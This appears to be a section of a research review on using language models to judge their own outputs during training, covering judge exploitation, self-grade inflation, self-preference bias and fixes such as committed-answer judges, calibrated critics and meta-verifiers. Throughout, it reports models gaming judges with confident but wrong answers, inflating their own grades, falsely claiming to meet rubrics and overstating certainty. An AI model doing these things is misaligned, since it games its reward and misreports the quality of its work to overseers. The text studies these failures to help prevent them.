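Before training, the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers and rejected about 4% of correct ones, so the gap between its acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy, $a$, was already 0.51. Training can widen this gap to at most $1-a$, when the judge accepts every answer, so a policy that is usually right can gain less by exploiting the judge. When the policy could reason before answering and was right 84% of the time, the gap was only 0.09, although the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers.

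Freezing the judge would not have helped. Zhou gave the original, untrained judge wrong answers from before and after a round of training, and its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 44% to 93%. The errors also fooled judges that had played no part in training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
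| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

These answers were shorter and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. They had no tell-tale openers or gibberish. In a control run that rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap barely changed, so the problem came from the self-judgement rather than DPO.

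To remedy this, Zhou makes the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. Using this procedure as the training reward prevented the inflation completely.

The fix is impressive, but the experiment suits it unusually well. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the policy got wrong, presumably because only the policy had to answer without reasoning. A judge without that advantage would often make the same mistakes as the policy and accept its wrong answers. The reward would then measure agreement between two answers from the same model, much like majority voting, and would likewise require answers that a program can compare.

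### Grade inflation

A policy can learn to raise its grades without writing more persuasive answers if training also rewards it for the grade itself. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer a question and then grade the answer between 0 and 1. They trained the models on the tokens of both the answer and the grade. In one run, the grade was the reward. In a control run, the models still graded their answers, but the reward was the true score.

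On one-sentence news summaries, the reward Llama gave itself rose to about 0.95, while its true score stayed around 0.05. A model that wrote no grades and trained on the true score reached about 0.20. The average grade exceeded the true score by 0.92 when the grade was used as the reward, and by 0.55 when it wasn't.

The difference between those two figures is more informative than either one, because the true score was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary. A good summary that is worded differently from the reference gets a low ROUGE score, so even a fair grade can look inflated. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, on film review classification. A policy can also inflate its grades while still doing the task, as Mistral did on single-digit arithmetic, where it kept 75% accuracy.

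Yuan and colleagues' loop avoids this direct route because it trains on the answers and not on the grades, but it doesn't avoid the indirect route that Zhou found.

### Do models favour their own answers?

Every candidate in the loop comes from the same policy, so a self-preference bonus given to all of the model's own answers cancels out when the program compares answers to the same prompt. A preference for the answers most typical of the model would still affect the comparison, and would sharpen the policy much as a confidence reward does.

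The size of the bias is disputed, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies confused this justified preference with bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate them by subtracting an independent judgement of quality from the grade a model gives itself. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), much of the preference is deserved, but stronger models are more inclined to favour their own answers when those answers are wrong. This is especially harmful in training, where it would reward the model's mistakes. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

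Rubrics seem to offer little protection against self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, and removing the rubric gave no evidence that rubrics reduce the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the bias arises because judges favor text that is predictable to them. Among the most predictable outputs, a ratio that would be 1 without self-preference was 1.48 for code and 1.03 for health questions. Predictability may therefore explain most of the bias in health but not in code.

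*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models chose story constraints from a shared list, then rated sets of choices without labels showing their source. Self-preference disappeared and even reversed slightly. This suggests that the bias usually comes from wording, which is what a policy can most easily adjust. All these studies tested fixed judges, so they don't show whether the bias grows over rounds of training.

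### Freezing and calibrating the grader

A frozen judge can't learn to inflate its grades, but Zhou's results show that the policy can still learn to fool it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrates the judge's probabilities on answers from four other models, then freezes the judge while Qwen3-1.7B trains against it. Across 25,600 of the policy's answers, the average reward never exceeded true accuracy. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same model.

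This is good evidence that a frozen judge can stay reliable while the policy changes. But the judge is a separate model calibrated on outside data, so this is again a trained judge rather than self-judgement.

### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot AI keeps the grader up to date instead. For creative writing and other open-ended tasks, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a critic that starts from the same model as the policy and learns to judge from preference data during supervised fine-tuning. The policy writes several responses, and the critic compares them in pairs against three sets of rubrics:

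- core rubrics for clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity
- prohibitions meant to stop reward exploitation
- rubrics that human annotators write for particular kinds of instruction.

Meanwhile, the critic keeps training on the policy's latest answers to questions that a program can check. Moonshot expects this training to improve the critic's judgement on other tasks too. That is plausible for reasoning and factual accuracy, but learning to recognise correct arithmetic teaches a critic little about judging poetry.

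The prohibitions bar a response from opening with praise for the user or explaining why it is a good response. *OPD Before RL* (2026) observed the second behavior when a separate judge did the grading. The judge gave high scores to answers that claimed to meet the rubric but left out the required derivation.

The rubrics also penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour a single clear answer, so they can reward confident prose much as self-certainty rewards confident token probabilities. Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make the model overstate its certainty.

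K2 won 65% of comparisons with ChatGPT-4o on Moonshot's own Chinese test and lost 17%. In July 2025 it ranked fifth in a public contest based on more than 3,000 blind votes. These results are for the whole model, so they don't show how much self-critique contributed. The critic also relies on preference data, human rubrics and checkable tasks, which makes it much closer to a trained judge than to a model marking its own work.

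### Compute as Teacher

In *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the model produces the standard for grading its responses but does not grade them. The policy writes eight responses, and a frozen copy of the initial policy combines them into one improved response, which stands in for the reference answer. In mathematics, a response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the one in the combined response.

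For health questions, the frozen copy uses the stand-in answer to write at least five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response recommends seeing a doctor. GPT-4o checks each response against these criteria, and the reward is the fraction of them that the response meets.

| | HealthBench: before | combined response | trained policy | MATH-500: before | combined response | trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
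| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The trained policies did better than the combined responses that first taught them, although for Qwen another table in the paper gives the combined responses 0.44 and 0.86, which would reverse the order. (For MATH-500, training used the test questions without their answers.)

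Combining responses can produce correct answers that majority voting misses. Qwen's combined answer differed from the majority answer on 4.8% of problems and was right in 86% of those cases. About 1% of the time, it was right when all eight responses were wrong. Combining also beat a simple confidence-based choice in Llama's HealthBench runs, which scored 0.38 with the combined answer as the stand-in and 0.33 with the least surprising response.

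The model's criteria worked about as well as physicians' criteria. They led to a higher score with Gemma (0.43 against 0.39), the same score with Qwen and a slightly lower one with Llama. But GPT-4o scored both the training responses and the final test, so some of the gain may be specific to GPT-4o's scoring. The run closest to self-grading used Llama 3.1 8B, the same model as the untrained policy, to score the training responses. It reached 0.48 on the final test, compared with 0.54 when Llama 3.3 70B scored the training responses. A related 70-billion-parameter Llama graded the final test for this comparison, which may have favoured the run with the larger judge.

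Training stops helping once the eight responses agree, because combining them then adds little. Jayalath and colleagues also penalised responses longer than 750 tokens to discourage padding. A stronger outside model still scores the responses to health questions, so this version also depends on a trained judge.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs are a natural use for self-grading, since most have no short final answer to compare with a reference. But Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tends to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily finds flaws.

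The verifier was therefore trained first, to predict the scores mathematicians had given sample proofs: 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). It could still predict the right score while reporting flaws that didn't exist, so a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from experts to check whether the reported flaws were real. With its feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the meta-verifier itself.

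The policy then writes a proof and its own assessment of the proof. If $s$ is the verifier's score, $s'$ the policy's score for itself and $q$ the quality of its assessment, a correctly formatted output earns

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q$$

With $q=1$, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Policy admits it | Policy claims 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

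In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model was always rewarded for giving itself a high grade. Here, a high grade is rewarded only when the verifier agrees with it, and the model does best by finding and fixing the flaws in its proof before submitting it.

As the policy improves, its errors get harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training data. The program samples many analyses of each new proof and has the meta-verifier check any reported flaws. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

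The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It achieved these results by keeping 64 candidate proofs per problem and checking each one 64 times. At this stage one model wrote and checked all the proofs, but it had learned to check them by training on expert scores. Shao and colleagues also had mathematicians mark the competition proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's grading of its own work.
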